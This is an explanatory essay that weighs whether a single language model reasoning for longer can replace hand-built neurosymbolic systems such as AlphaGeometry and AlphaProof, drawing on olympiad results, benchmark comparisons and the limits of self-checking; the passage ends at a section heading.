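# Can one language model that reasons for longer replace hand-built neurosymbolic systems? The evidence from the Mathematical Olympiad

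## The argument and the terms it uses

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for secondary-school students, and AI laboratories now use its problems to test mathematical reasoning. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which combined neural networks with separate programs for symbolic reasoning. In 2025 it reached gold with a single language model, a version of Google's Gemini, which took the problems in their ordinary wording and wrote its proofs in prose. Some researchers at Google conclude from this change that AI in general no longer needs the separate symbolic programs, because a good enough general model can do their work if it is given longer to reason.

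### The competition and the basic concepts

According to IMO's *What is IMO?*, contestants face six problems from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), geometry and number theory. They have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems without a calculator. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Full marks require a complete written proof, so a program cannot earn them by guessing the right number. About half the contestants receive medals, and the organisers set the cutoffs so that the ratio of gold to silver to bronze is roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold, and the score needed varies from year to year with the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the field.

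A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts well how a text continues. The network processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting the next.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can use partial results in later steps. Writing more text also means more computation on the problem. A laboratory can add still more by running many chains in parallel and combining the results. Both are ways of reasoning for longer, and both draw on the inference budget, which is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model.

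Much of these models' recent skill at mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Yi Tay, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped to train the 2025 olympiad model, explains its current form in Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* (2026), a podcast interview. The model produces its own attempts, some check rewards the good ones, and the model trains on those. Tay contrasts this with imitation, where a model copies somebody else's successful work. The method depends on the check, which is easy when a program only has to compare a number with the right answer. A proof several pages long is much harder to grade, unless someone first converts it into a language that a program can verify.

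In a formal language, such as Lean, the best-known example here, every statement has an exact meaning, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. A symbolic engine is a program that manipulates explicit symbols by rules people wrote. A geometry engine, for instance, might include the rule that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and apply this and similar rules to a figure until it derives the statement to be proved. A neurosymbolic system divides the work between a neural network and a symbolic engine. It is hand-built to the extent that people designed its parts for one domain, rather than having a model learn them from data or write them.

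Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the trade-off between reliability and data behind the case for combining language models with symbolic systems. A program can verify a formal proof, but people have written very few of them. Models that work in ordinary language have far more text to learn from, but they can "hallucinate plausible but incorrect intermediate reasoning steps".

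### Who makes the argument

Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, stated the argument most clearly in February 2026, in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. The host, Shawn Wang, remarked that merging symbolic systems with language models had been a core belief in the field until people decided to do everything in the language model. Dean thought the shift made sense. He described the 2025 system as "roughly the production model with a little bit more inference budget" and concluded that "now you don't need the specialized model". He said that general models will win out over specialised ones "in most cases". Separate symbolic components "never made sense to me", he added, partly because he doubts that brains contain any.

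Dean's precedent was machine learning between about 2013 and 2016, when engineers trained one network to recognise street signs and another to transcribe speech, before general models took over such jobs. This supports his claim that general models beat specialised ones, but not his claim that learned systems beat hand-built ones, because the older networks had also learned their skills from data. AlphaGeometry 2 was both specialised and partly hand-built, so its loss to a general model fits both claims. Later in the same conversation, Dean qualified the first claim by allowing for models with extra training in a field such as healthcare, and for modules that a main model could call on. He made no similar allowance for symbolic engines.

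Tay's reasoning is more about strategy. Wang told him he would have expected the laboratory to keep AlphaProof and try a bit harder, since the 2024 entry had fallen just short of gold. Tay replied by asking, if the model cannot reach gold at the olympiad, "then can we get to AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The Latent Space show notes call the decision to abandon symbolic systems "bold and non-consensus". By Tay's account, the leaders of the olympiad effort made that decision, and he trained the model they asked for.

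Tay's question is a good reason to run the experiment, because a laboratory that wants one general system learns more from entering that system than from entering a specialist, whichever would score higher. But the question does not show that the specialist is worse. His separate argument against specialised systems is that there would be no end to building them. Mathematics would need one engine, chemistry another, and so on for every field, whereas the aim is one model for everything. He expects models to absorb most of what such engines do and to call a tool for the rest.

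Alexander Wei, of the OpenAI team that also reached gold in 2025, expressed a similar preference for general methods, telling Scientific American that the team wanted methods that "don't just work for math". That preference leaves open whether symbolic parts have a future, as does Google DeepMind's official account of its own result. Google DeepMind dropped AlphaProof from its 2025 olympiad entry, but Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that work on AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry was continuing. They expected the most useful systems to combine fluent language with verified reasoning in formal languages.

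### The bitter lesson

The view is older than the olympiad results. Wang, talking to Dean, called it by its usual name, "the bitter lesson", which is the title of a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a domain into their programs. This helps at first, but later the approach stops improving and even gets in the way, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that can use more and more computation.

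Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech and vision. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Search also succeeded in Go two decades later, in programs that learned by playing themselves. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that only search and learning seem to scale without limit. He also warned against giving programs built-in, simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries.

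The olympiad only partly fits as a fifth case. AlphaGeometry 2's deduction rules can be compared to the phonemes, but AlphaProof fits much less well. It couples a language model to AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go, and it searches for proofs after practising on millions of problems. Sutton recommends this combination of search and learning. People did build the formal language and its checker by hand, but these play roughly the part that the rules of the game play in chess. The bitter lesson is a reason not to write geometrical know-how into a program, but it gives little reason not to let a program search in Lean.

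It is also unclear whether the lesson favours language models. Sutton left the question open when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised it in *Richard Sutton*, an interview of September 2025. He said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In any case, the lesson generalises from a few historical cases and concerns the long run. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so a neurosymbolic system could be the best tool for some job for years without contradicting him.

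### The premises

Neither Dean nor Tay lays the argument out in steps. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. The 2024 systems needed their hand-built symbolic parts to reach silver.
2. In 2025 a single model reached gold without such parts.
3. The general model and its longer reasoning caused the gain.
4. What holds for olympiad problems also holds for the other work that symbolic systems do.
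5. What holds for problems stated in words also holds for the physical world.

The word "needed" in Premise 1 implies that the 2024 result would not have been possible without symbolic parts. That year Google DeepMind also tried a Gemini-based system that reasoned in ordinary language on the same six problems. The laboratory reported that the results "showed great promise" but gave no score. That system may have been able to win a medal by itself, in which case symbolic parts were only one of the ways to reach silver. This would undermine the claim that symbolic parts went from indispensable to unnecessary between one summer and the next, though it would not strengthen the case for symbolic systems.

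Premise 2 is hard to dispute where it says the model had no symbolic parts. Luong and Lockhart report that the model worked entirely in natural language, from the official problem descriptions to the finished proofs. Later results also support the premise. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports a perfect score for a model from the Chinese company RedNote. The word "single" is doubtful, however, because the 2025 entry explored several solutions in parallel and combined them.

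Dean's summary and the official account differ on premise 3. Dean mentions a production model and some extra inference budget, but Luong and Lockhart list several other additions. The team trained this version of Gemini further, using new reinforcement learning techniques and data on theorem proving. It also gave the model access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and included general hints on approaching olympiad problems in the instructions. None of these additions is a symbolic engine, so they don't affect premise 2. They do make it harder to say how much of the gain came from longer reasoning, how much from a year's general improvement in Gemini, and how much from preparation for this particular kind of exam. Such preparation is awkward for the argument, because preparing a model for one domain is a mild form of the specialisation that the model is supposed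 to have made unnecessary.

The other two premises are extrapolations. An olympiad problem has a complete statement and a solution short enough for a person to find in an afternoon, and expert graders check the result. Symbolic systems often have to work without these conditions. A user may want one because no expert will read the output, and a gold medal awarded by human graders is weak evidence about such uses. Premise 4 therefore needs evidence from outside the competition.

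Premise 5 is the boldest. Sutton rejected something close to it when Patel asked why a model that had won gold could not extend its success to other domains. Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions and making a model of the physical world are "very different things", because the empirical world has to be learned. Fei-Fei Li and Justin Johnson, who build models of three-dimensional space, take a milder position. In their interview with Latent Space, they aimed to complement language models with models of the physical world. Someone who accepts only the first four premises believes that a language model can take over from symbolic systems in mathematics and perhaps in programming, but is not committed to any claim about robots.

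### What "replace" can mean

How much of this the argument needs depends on what it means for one model to "replace" a symbolic system. People switch between at least three meanings.

On the weakest reading of "replace", the model matches the symbolic system's results on some set of tasks. For olympiad problems, premise 2 is nearly enough to establish this, whatever caused the gain, and comparing scores can settle it.

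A stronger meaning is that the model is the better choice in practice. That depends on cost, speed, reliability, the labour of building the system and the quality of the alternative. Dean's "in most cases" and Tay's complaint that there is no end to specialised systems both concern this meaning. The 2024 and 2025 results are an imperfect guide, because they compare a symbolic system with a language model from a year later. A fair test would compare the new model with the best neurosymbolic system that someone could build with that same model inside it. A single model could quite possibly match the old system and still do worse than the new neurosymbolic one.

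In its strongest sense, the claim is that symbolic parts are unnecessary in principle, because a large enough model with enough time to reason could do anything they do. Dean's remark that separate symbolic components never made sense to him is close to this view. This claim can be true even if the practical one is false. A model might multiply two long numbers correctly by writing out every step, but using a calculator would still be more sensible. Tay uses the calculator to make the opposite point, that early language models could not do its job and current ones partly can. But he told Latent Space that it is an open question whether some things cannot be expressed in a model's parameters, and nobody knows where that limit lies. Finding it requires an argument about what such networks can and cannot compute, which more medals will not provide.

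## What a hand-built neurosymbolic system is

Google DeepMind entered two neurosymbolic systems in the 2024 olympiad, and they divide the work between a neural network and a symbolic program differently. In AlphaGeometry, the network suggests points to add to a figure, and a geometry program does all the proving. In AlphaProof, the network suggests every step of the proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. Whether one general model can replace such systems depends on what the network and the program each contribute. In geometry, the program contributes a surprising amount, since a fast geometry program with randomly added points does about as well as the original AlphaGeometry.

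### AlphaGeometry

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a system that proves only plane geometry theorems, in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. Trinh and Luong (2024) noted in their announcement, *AlphaGeometry*, that typically two of the six problems at an olympiad are geometry problems, so the system could attempt only a third of the exam.

A person first has to write the problem in a small formal language with nine kinds of statement: that two segments are equally long, that two lines are parallel or perpendicular, that three points lie on a line or four on a circle, that two angles or two ratios of lengths are equal, or that an angle or ratio has a given value. They must also build the figure one point at a time, defining each new point by at most two such statements, so that a program can draw and measure it. The engine uses the measurements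 to check side conditions, for instance that three points do not lie on one line.

The symbolic engine then derives everything it can from the givens. One part of it, the deductive database, holds rules of the form "if these statements are true, so is this one" and applies them wherever they fit. Such rules cope badly with long chains of adding and subtracting angles, which olympiad proofs are full of. A second, algebraic part handles these by turning them into linear equations. The equality of the angles ABC and XYZ, for example, becomes

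s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ),

where s(AB) is the angle between the line AB and the horizontal, ignoring multiples of 180°. Ratios become linear too once the engine takes logarithms, so that AB/CD = EF/GH turns into log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine collects the equations in a matrix and applies Gaussian elimination, the textbook method of combining equations to get rid of unknowns. From a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e, it finds that b = d, which is not obvious from any of the three equations alone. New equalities go back to the deduction rules, whose conclusions supply new equations, and so on until neither part produces anything new. This usually takes a few seconds and at most a few minutes.

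If the goal is among the derived statements, the problem is solved. Otherwise, more computing will not help, because the rules only connect points that are already in the figure. The proof then needs an auxiliary construction (an extra point, line or circle), and there are infinitely many to choose from. The language model reads the problem and any earlier constructions and writes one more, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. The engine runs again on the larger figure, and the loop repeats up to 16 times.

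The system tries many constructions at once using beam search. At each round, it keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions and extends only those. Trinh and colleagues gave the network four graphics processors per problem and the engine 10,000 ordinary processors shared across the test problems. The network was tiny by current standards, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, and had trained only on geometry statements.

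### One proof, step by step

The developers' introductory example is the theorem that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) writes it in the formal language. The givens are `triangle a b c` and `a b = a c`. The goal is `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, meaning that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. The proof runs as follows.

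| Step | What happens | Which part supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From AB = AC alone, the deductions run out before reaching the goal. | Engine |
| 2 | Let D be the midpoint of BC. | Network |
| 3 | BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on one line. | Engine |
| 4 | AB = AC, BD = DC, and AD is common to both, so triangles ABD and ACD are congruent. | Engine |
| 5 | Angle ABD therefore equals angle ACD. | Engine |
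| 6 | D lies on BC, so these are the base angles, and they are equal. | Engine |

The network contributes one line, the only one that does not follow from the lines before it. The choice of the midpoint needs no justification. If the network had picked a useless point, it would have wasted one run of the engine, but it could not have introduced a false statement into the proof, because it makes no deductions.

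The example is slightly artificial. The documentation of Newclid, an open replacement for AlphaGeometry's software, lists a rule named "Isosceles triangle" among those inherited from the original. With that rule, the real engine would presumably finish at step 1 and never call the network. How much the network has to do therefore depends on how many theorems people have written into the engine. The network has more to do on harder problems. For Problem 3 of the 2015 olympiad, it added three points to a proof of 109 steps.

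### Where the training problems came from

Almost nobody writes geometry proofs in a formal language, so Trinh and colleagues had the engine produce them. A program drew nearly a billion random figures, and the engine derived what it could from each. For every derived statement, the program traced back through the deductions to find the smallest set of givens the proof needed.

The program also used this tracing to find auxiliary constructions. Suppose a random figure contains a triangle with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC, and the engine derives that the base angles are equal. The theorem can be stated with only A, B, C and the equal sides, but the proof also uses D. The program therefore moves D from the givens to the start of the proof, as a construction. The solution now begins "let D be the midpoint of BC", and a network trained on enough of these examples learns to write such lines.

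The method ran on 100,000 processors for three days and produced about 500 million examples, of which 100 million were distinct. Nine million of those contained an auxiliary construction. The network trained on all 100 million and then again on the nine million. On a test set of 30 olympiad problems, none of which were in the training data, the full system solved 25. It solved 21 without the first training stage and 23 without the second.

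AlphaGeometry's engine therefore proves theorems and also produced the data from which the network learned all its geometry. Without the engine, the network would have had to be trained in some other way.

### AlphaGeometry 2

The first AlphaGeometry's language could express only 66% of the geometry problems set at olympiads from 2000 to 2024. It could not represent the task of finding an angle's size, a sum of several lengths, or what happens as a point moves. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the language to cover these cases, which raised the share to 88%. They also let several statements jointly define a point, so their program draws the figure by searching numerically for coordinates that satisfy all the statements. It found such coordinates for 43 of 44 problems.

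The engine changed as well. The old one could not handle two names for the same point, which ruled out a common proof technique. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and we want to prove that X lies on a certain circle. It is often easier to introduce X′ as a point where a meets the circle and prove that X′ lies on b. Since a and b meet only once, X and X′ must be the same point. The new engine can reason this way, provided the network proposes X′. It is also far faster. On 25 olympiad problems that the engine cannot solve alone, its average time to run out of deductions fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds.

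A larger network, built on Gemini and trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems, replaced the old one. Before proposing a construction, it now receives the facts the engine has already derived, those that would follow if the goal were true, and those that appear to hold when the program measures the figure. Several searches with different settings run in parallel and share any facts they prove about the original problem.

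The olympiads of those 25 years included 45 geometry problems, which the team split into 50 formal ones. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of these, and its predecessor solved 27. The new engine alone solved 16. Of the eight problems AlphaGeometry 2 failed to solve, six involved inequalities or a variable number of points, which the formal language still cannot express. The other two called for advanced techniques, such as inversion and projective geometry, that nobody had programmed into the engine. The system solved only 20 of 30 especially hard problems that experts had proposed for past olympiads but that were never used.

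Chervonyi and colleagues also asked their network to write entire proofs without the engine. It could not complete any, although most of its steps were correct. They took this as a sign that language models might one day manage without such tools, but thought the tools would remain essential until models became faster and stopped hallucinating.

### AlphaProof

An engine built from geometry rules is no use in algebra or number theory, so Google DeepMind built AlphaProof for those subjects. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof works in Lean, the general-purpose formal language, where a proof is usually a series of commands called tactics. Lean displays what is known and what remains to be proved, and updates this after each tactic. One tactic in the paper introduces p as the smallest prime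 factor of n! + 1, the decisive idea in a well-known proof that there are infinitely many primes. This step plays the same role as the midpoint in the isosceles triangle, but AlphaProof's network proposes the routine steps as well as the inspired ones.

The network has 3 billion parameters. It reads Lean's display and produces a list of tactics to try, together with an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. A search program uses both to grow a tree of partial proofs. At each state s it follows the tactic a with the highest value of

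Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s,a) + 1).

Q is close to 1 when the proof seems nearly finished and shrinks as the estimated number of remaining steps grows. π is the probability the network assigned to the tactic, τ is a setting that sharpens or flattens those probabilities, and c sets how much the search explores. N(s) counts the search's earlier choices at this state, and N(s,a) counts how often it chose this tactic. The second term is therefore large for tactics that the network rated as probable but the search has rarely chosen. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proof, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest.

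AlphaProof's network first learned to predict text in code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written proofs. The next stage, reinforcement learning, required far more problems than people had formalised. A version of Gemini therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing many variants of each, for a total of about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement. Many translations were wrong, but they were still usable because a mistranslated problem is still a precise claim that is true or false. Lean checked every attempt, so no person had to grade them, and the network trained on the successful ones.

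For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it receives the problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof trains on these until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues tested this on 258 past olympiad problems outside geometry. AlphaProof solved 33% of them with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips and 44% with twelve hours. With the extra training, which used an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 58%.

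AlphaProof is much less hand-built than AlphaGeometry, because nobody wrote olympiad strategies into it. It still relies on a lot of human work beyond the checker. Mathlib supplies thousands of established theorems and some powerful tactics, including one that settles linear arithmetic questions automatically. The team added about a hundred elementary theorems and several tactics of its own. Because of these tactics, a single step by the network can trigger a large symbolic computation.

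### The 2024 olympiad

Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand as soon as the organisers released them. The judges had agreed to this beforehand because they wanted to test whether the system could solve the problems, not translate them. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked basic notions that olympiad geometry needs, such as the circle inscribed in a triangle.

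| Problem | Subject | System | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved in 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | Solved in 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | Solved in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | Not solved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | Solved in 2–3 days |

Two mathematicians with olympiad gold medals, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave full marks to all four solutions, for a total of 28 points out of 42. Google DeepMind reports that only five of the 609 human contestants solved Problem 6. Gold began at 29, so one mark for partial progress on either combinatorics problem would have raised the system from silver to gold. Human contestants can earn a mark or two that way, but the system scored nothing on the problems it did not finish.

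Problem 4 concerned two angles in a triangle ABC, one of them at its incentre I, the centre of the inscribed circle. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, E, on line BI so that angle AEB is a right angle. This created the similar triangles the engine needed. Contestants would more typically have used trigonometry or complex numbers.

AlphaProof also relied on an ordinary language model. Several problems asked contestants to find something, such as all functions with a given property, but Lean can only check a claim that somebody has already stated. Hubert and colleagues therefore had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 500 candidate answers to each such problem. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong ones for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. The candidates included the right answer every time. The silver medal therefore depended on human translators, a general language model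 that guessed answers, and two specialised systems. A year later, Gemini needed neither the translators nor the extra days, as Luong and Lockhart stressed.

### How much the neural half contributed

On the 30-problem test set, AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 problems alone and 25 when the network suggested auxiliary points. Trinh and colleagues also tried other sources of suggestions. The engine solved 15 problems with suggestions from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and 18 with construction rules written by people. The network's advantage was therefore eleven problems over no suggestions, but seven over the best alternative they tried. Later work with purely symbolic methods has narrowed this lead.

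The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published one of those methods in 1978. It replaces geometrical reasoning with algebra on coordinates. If the isosceles triangle has B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y), the given AB = AC simplifies to c(2x − c) = 0. The base angles have tangents y/x and y/(c − x), so the goal becomes y(2x − c) = 0. The left side of the goal times c equals the left side of the given times y, so the goal follows whenever c is not zero, that is, whenever B and C are different points. Wu's method finds such conditions automatically, and here it needs no midpoint. However, the polynomials can become enormous, and a human reader learns very little from the resulting proof.

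Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved only 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran it again and solved 15, even though they could not translate four of the problems into their software. Wu's method solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds on a laptop. They then ran it alongside AlphaGeometry's engine and accepted whichever finished first, which solved 21 problems without any neural network. AlphaGeometry had failed on two of the problems that Wu's method solved, so adding Wu's method to the full system raised the total to 27.

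*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) kept the loop of construction and deduction but replaced the network with simple rules for choosing points. Its program, HAGeo, measures the figure and looks for coincidences, such as three lines through one point or a midpoint lying on a circle. It picks from these and some random constructions, adds points in up to six rounds and runs the deduction engine. It makes up to 4,096 attempts per problem. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems on one 64-core machine. It also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 olympiads in under 20 seconds each. With purely random constructions, it still solved 25 of the 30.

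| Method | Neural network | Solved, out of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | Yes | 0 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method alone | No | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Engine with human-written construction rules | No | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine and Wu's method | No | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
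| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 (24 after a correction) | Trinh and colleagues; Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | No | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| Average human gold medallist | – | 25.9 | Trinh and Luong |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Yes | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| HAGeo | No | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |

The result for random points does not show that AlphaGeometry's network had learned nothing, because HAGeo's engine runs about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for one point. A clean test would give the old network and the random generator the same engine and the same number of attempts, but Duan and colleagues did not run one. The result also rests on only 30 problems, most of them fairly easy for an olympiad.

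Duan and colleagues therefore assembled 409 problems with difficulty ratings from human solvers. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of them, the random-point method solved 204, and HAGeo solved 263, or 287 with four times as many attempts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGeometry, because Duan's team cut its beam size from 512 to 16 to fit the time limit. Of the 65 hardest problems, HAGeo solved at most nine, and the other two methods solved only two each.

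Duan and colleagues did not include AlphaGeometry 2 in their comparison on the 409 problems. Some evidence suggests that a better network still helps on the hardest problems. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces InternGeometry, a language model that operates a symbolic geometry engine. It solved 44 of the 50 olympiad problems, including the two that AlphaGeometry 2 had tried and failed to solve. It was trained on 13,000 examples, compared with 300 million for AlphaGeometry 2.

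In AlphaProof, the network clearly matters a great deal. Hubert and colleagues compared versions from different stages of training, using the same search program. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems after only 300 search steps per problem, and early versions could not reach that level even with far more steps. A geometry engine can work out all the consequences of a figure in seconds, so a poor guess wastes little time. In Lean, the choice of tactics at every step is open-ended, so there are soon too many branches to search without guidance.

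The first premise of the argument for a single model is that the 2024 systems needed their symbolic parts. In geometry they clearly did, and the neural network was closer to being optional. In early 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues reported that two language models working alone, OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini, each scored zero out of 50. The premise is less certain for algebra and number theory, because Google DeepMind never published a score for the natural-language system it tried in 2024. Either way, the general model that won gold a year later had to learn to do the deduction itself, a much bigger task than suggesting constructions such as a midpoint.

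### Reliability and its price

The main attraction of the hybrid design is that a wrong guess by the network cannot lead to a wrong proof. AlphaProof comes very close to this ideal. Lean's proof-checking core is separate from the network and the search, and it checks each finished proof again in an independent run. That run also confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

AlphaGeometry's guarantee is weaker because the same engine finds the deductions and checks them. Trinh and Luong reported that a computer had verified every solution, but Duan and colleagues found a mistake in the published proof of Problem 1 from 2020, where the ninth step assumes that three points lie on one line. Because of this mistake, which they suspect comes from a programming error, they count 24 solved problems instead of 25. *Newclid* (2024) replaces five of the original rules "for rigour",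 rewords nine others, and warns that AlphaGeometry's engine could apply rules that do not appear in its own rule files. AlphaGeometry's proofs are sound if people wrote and programmed the rules correctly, and checking that takes expert work too.

No checker can verify that the formal problem means the same as the original. Translation is a weak point in both systems, and in 2024 it was still hard to automate. AlphaProof's translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems on its first attempt. For AlphaGeometry 2, Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to prepare their test set, fewer than a fifth of the problems were translated automatically and passed a numerical check, and people had to repair or leave out the rest.

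Moving to a new subject also takes a lot of work. Trinh and colleagues thought their recipe could work outside geometry, but it would need a formal description of the new domain, a generator of random problems, a symbolic engine and a way to trace its deductions. They said that building powerful engines for other domains takes deep expertise, which supports Tay's complaint that there would be no end to such systems. Lean avoids part of the problem because it can express most of mathematics, though its library had too little olympiad geometry in 2024. The Lean approach also took a lot of computing, with about 100,000 chip-days to translate the training problems and another 80,000 for the main training.

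AlphaProof did worst in combinatorics. Even with the extra training on variants, it solved only 20% of past olympiad problems in that subject, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory. The formal language may be part of the reason. Combinatorics problems often describe a game or a process in everyday words, and turning that description into exact definitions can be a research task in itself. The automatic translator got only a third of its combinatorics sample right, which probably left AlphaProof with poorer training material. Human experts also found translation hard, and on the first day of the 2024 test they failed to produce a satisfactory Lean version of Problem 5.

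## What counts as a single model that reasons for longer

Google's 2025 olympiad model had no symbolic engine or proof checker, so it had to catch its own mistakes. The usual explanation for how it did this is "longer reasoning", which covers several techniques. Some change the model's weights. Others keep the weights fixed and change how often ordinary code calls the model, and with what instructions. A system that makes thousands of these calls is very different from one model thinking hard, so it matters how broadly "single" is defined.

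### Rewarding and lengthening the chain of thought

When reinforcement learning rewards chains of thought that end in the right answer, nobody prescribes the steps. Habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as trying small cases or rechecking a calculation, become more common, and the chains get longer. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) credits long chains for the 79.8% that the model DeepSeek-R1 scored on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a qualifying contest with numerical answers.

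This kind of reward works much less well for proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and that many theorems have no final answer to compare. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, give an example from OpenAI's model o3. The problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. The model tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b, found that a = 5 and b = 0 work, and concluded that g(x) = 5x was the only solution. That answer is right, but the model had not ruled out any function whose graph is not a straight line. A program that checks only the final answer would give this solution full reward, although an olympiad grader would give it few points or none.

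Reasoning chains are also limited in length. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens for thinking. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports that the model almost always reached this limit on its first attempt at an olympiad problem, and that the limit was too low for a typical problem. Huang and Yang therefore gave the model its own draft to improve, which allowed it another 32,768 tokens. With this step, a scaffold (the ordinary code around the model) helps extend the reasoning.

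### Parallel attempts and the problem of choosing

A laboratory can also run many attempts side by side. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries. The chance that 32 independent attempts all fail is 0.9³², or about 3%, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one proof is correct. But on average about 29 of the 32 proofs will be wrong, and someone has to pick out a right one, because a proof chosen at random is still right only 10% of the time.

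Making 32 attempts at each problem helps if the attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success. But a model with an average success rate of 10% could also always solve one problem in ten and never solve the others, because it lacks some idea they require. In that case, 32 attempts are no better than one.

When the answer is a number, majority voting can choose among the chains' answers. If 30% of the chains reach the right number and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the right number wins. But if 40% reach the same wrong number, voting picks that one, and adding more chains makes this more certain. Proofs are harder to vote on because two correct proofs may have little in common, so the model can instead vote on whether a given proof is right. In an interview with Latent Space, Tay groups parallel sampling, voting, model judges and internal verification as forms of "self-consistency".

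Models were not very good at this kind of choosing in 2025. The evaluation project MathArena had several models write 32 solutions to each problem from that year's olympiad and select the most promising one themselves. Huang and Yang cite the resulting scores, none of which would have earned a medal: 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4% for xAI's Grok-4 and 38.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

A fairly good checker can be disappointing. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 90 right proofs and 90 wrong ones, so half of the proofs it accepts are wrong.

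| Independent checks passed | Right proofs left | Wrong proofs left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 59 | 0.009 | 99.98% |

After one check, an accepted proof is right only half the time, because wrong proofs far outnumbered right ones to begin with. This gets worse as problems get harder. If only 10 of the 1,000 proofs are right, even two independent checks leave about 8 right proofs and 10 wrong ones.

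### Training a model to check itself

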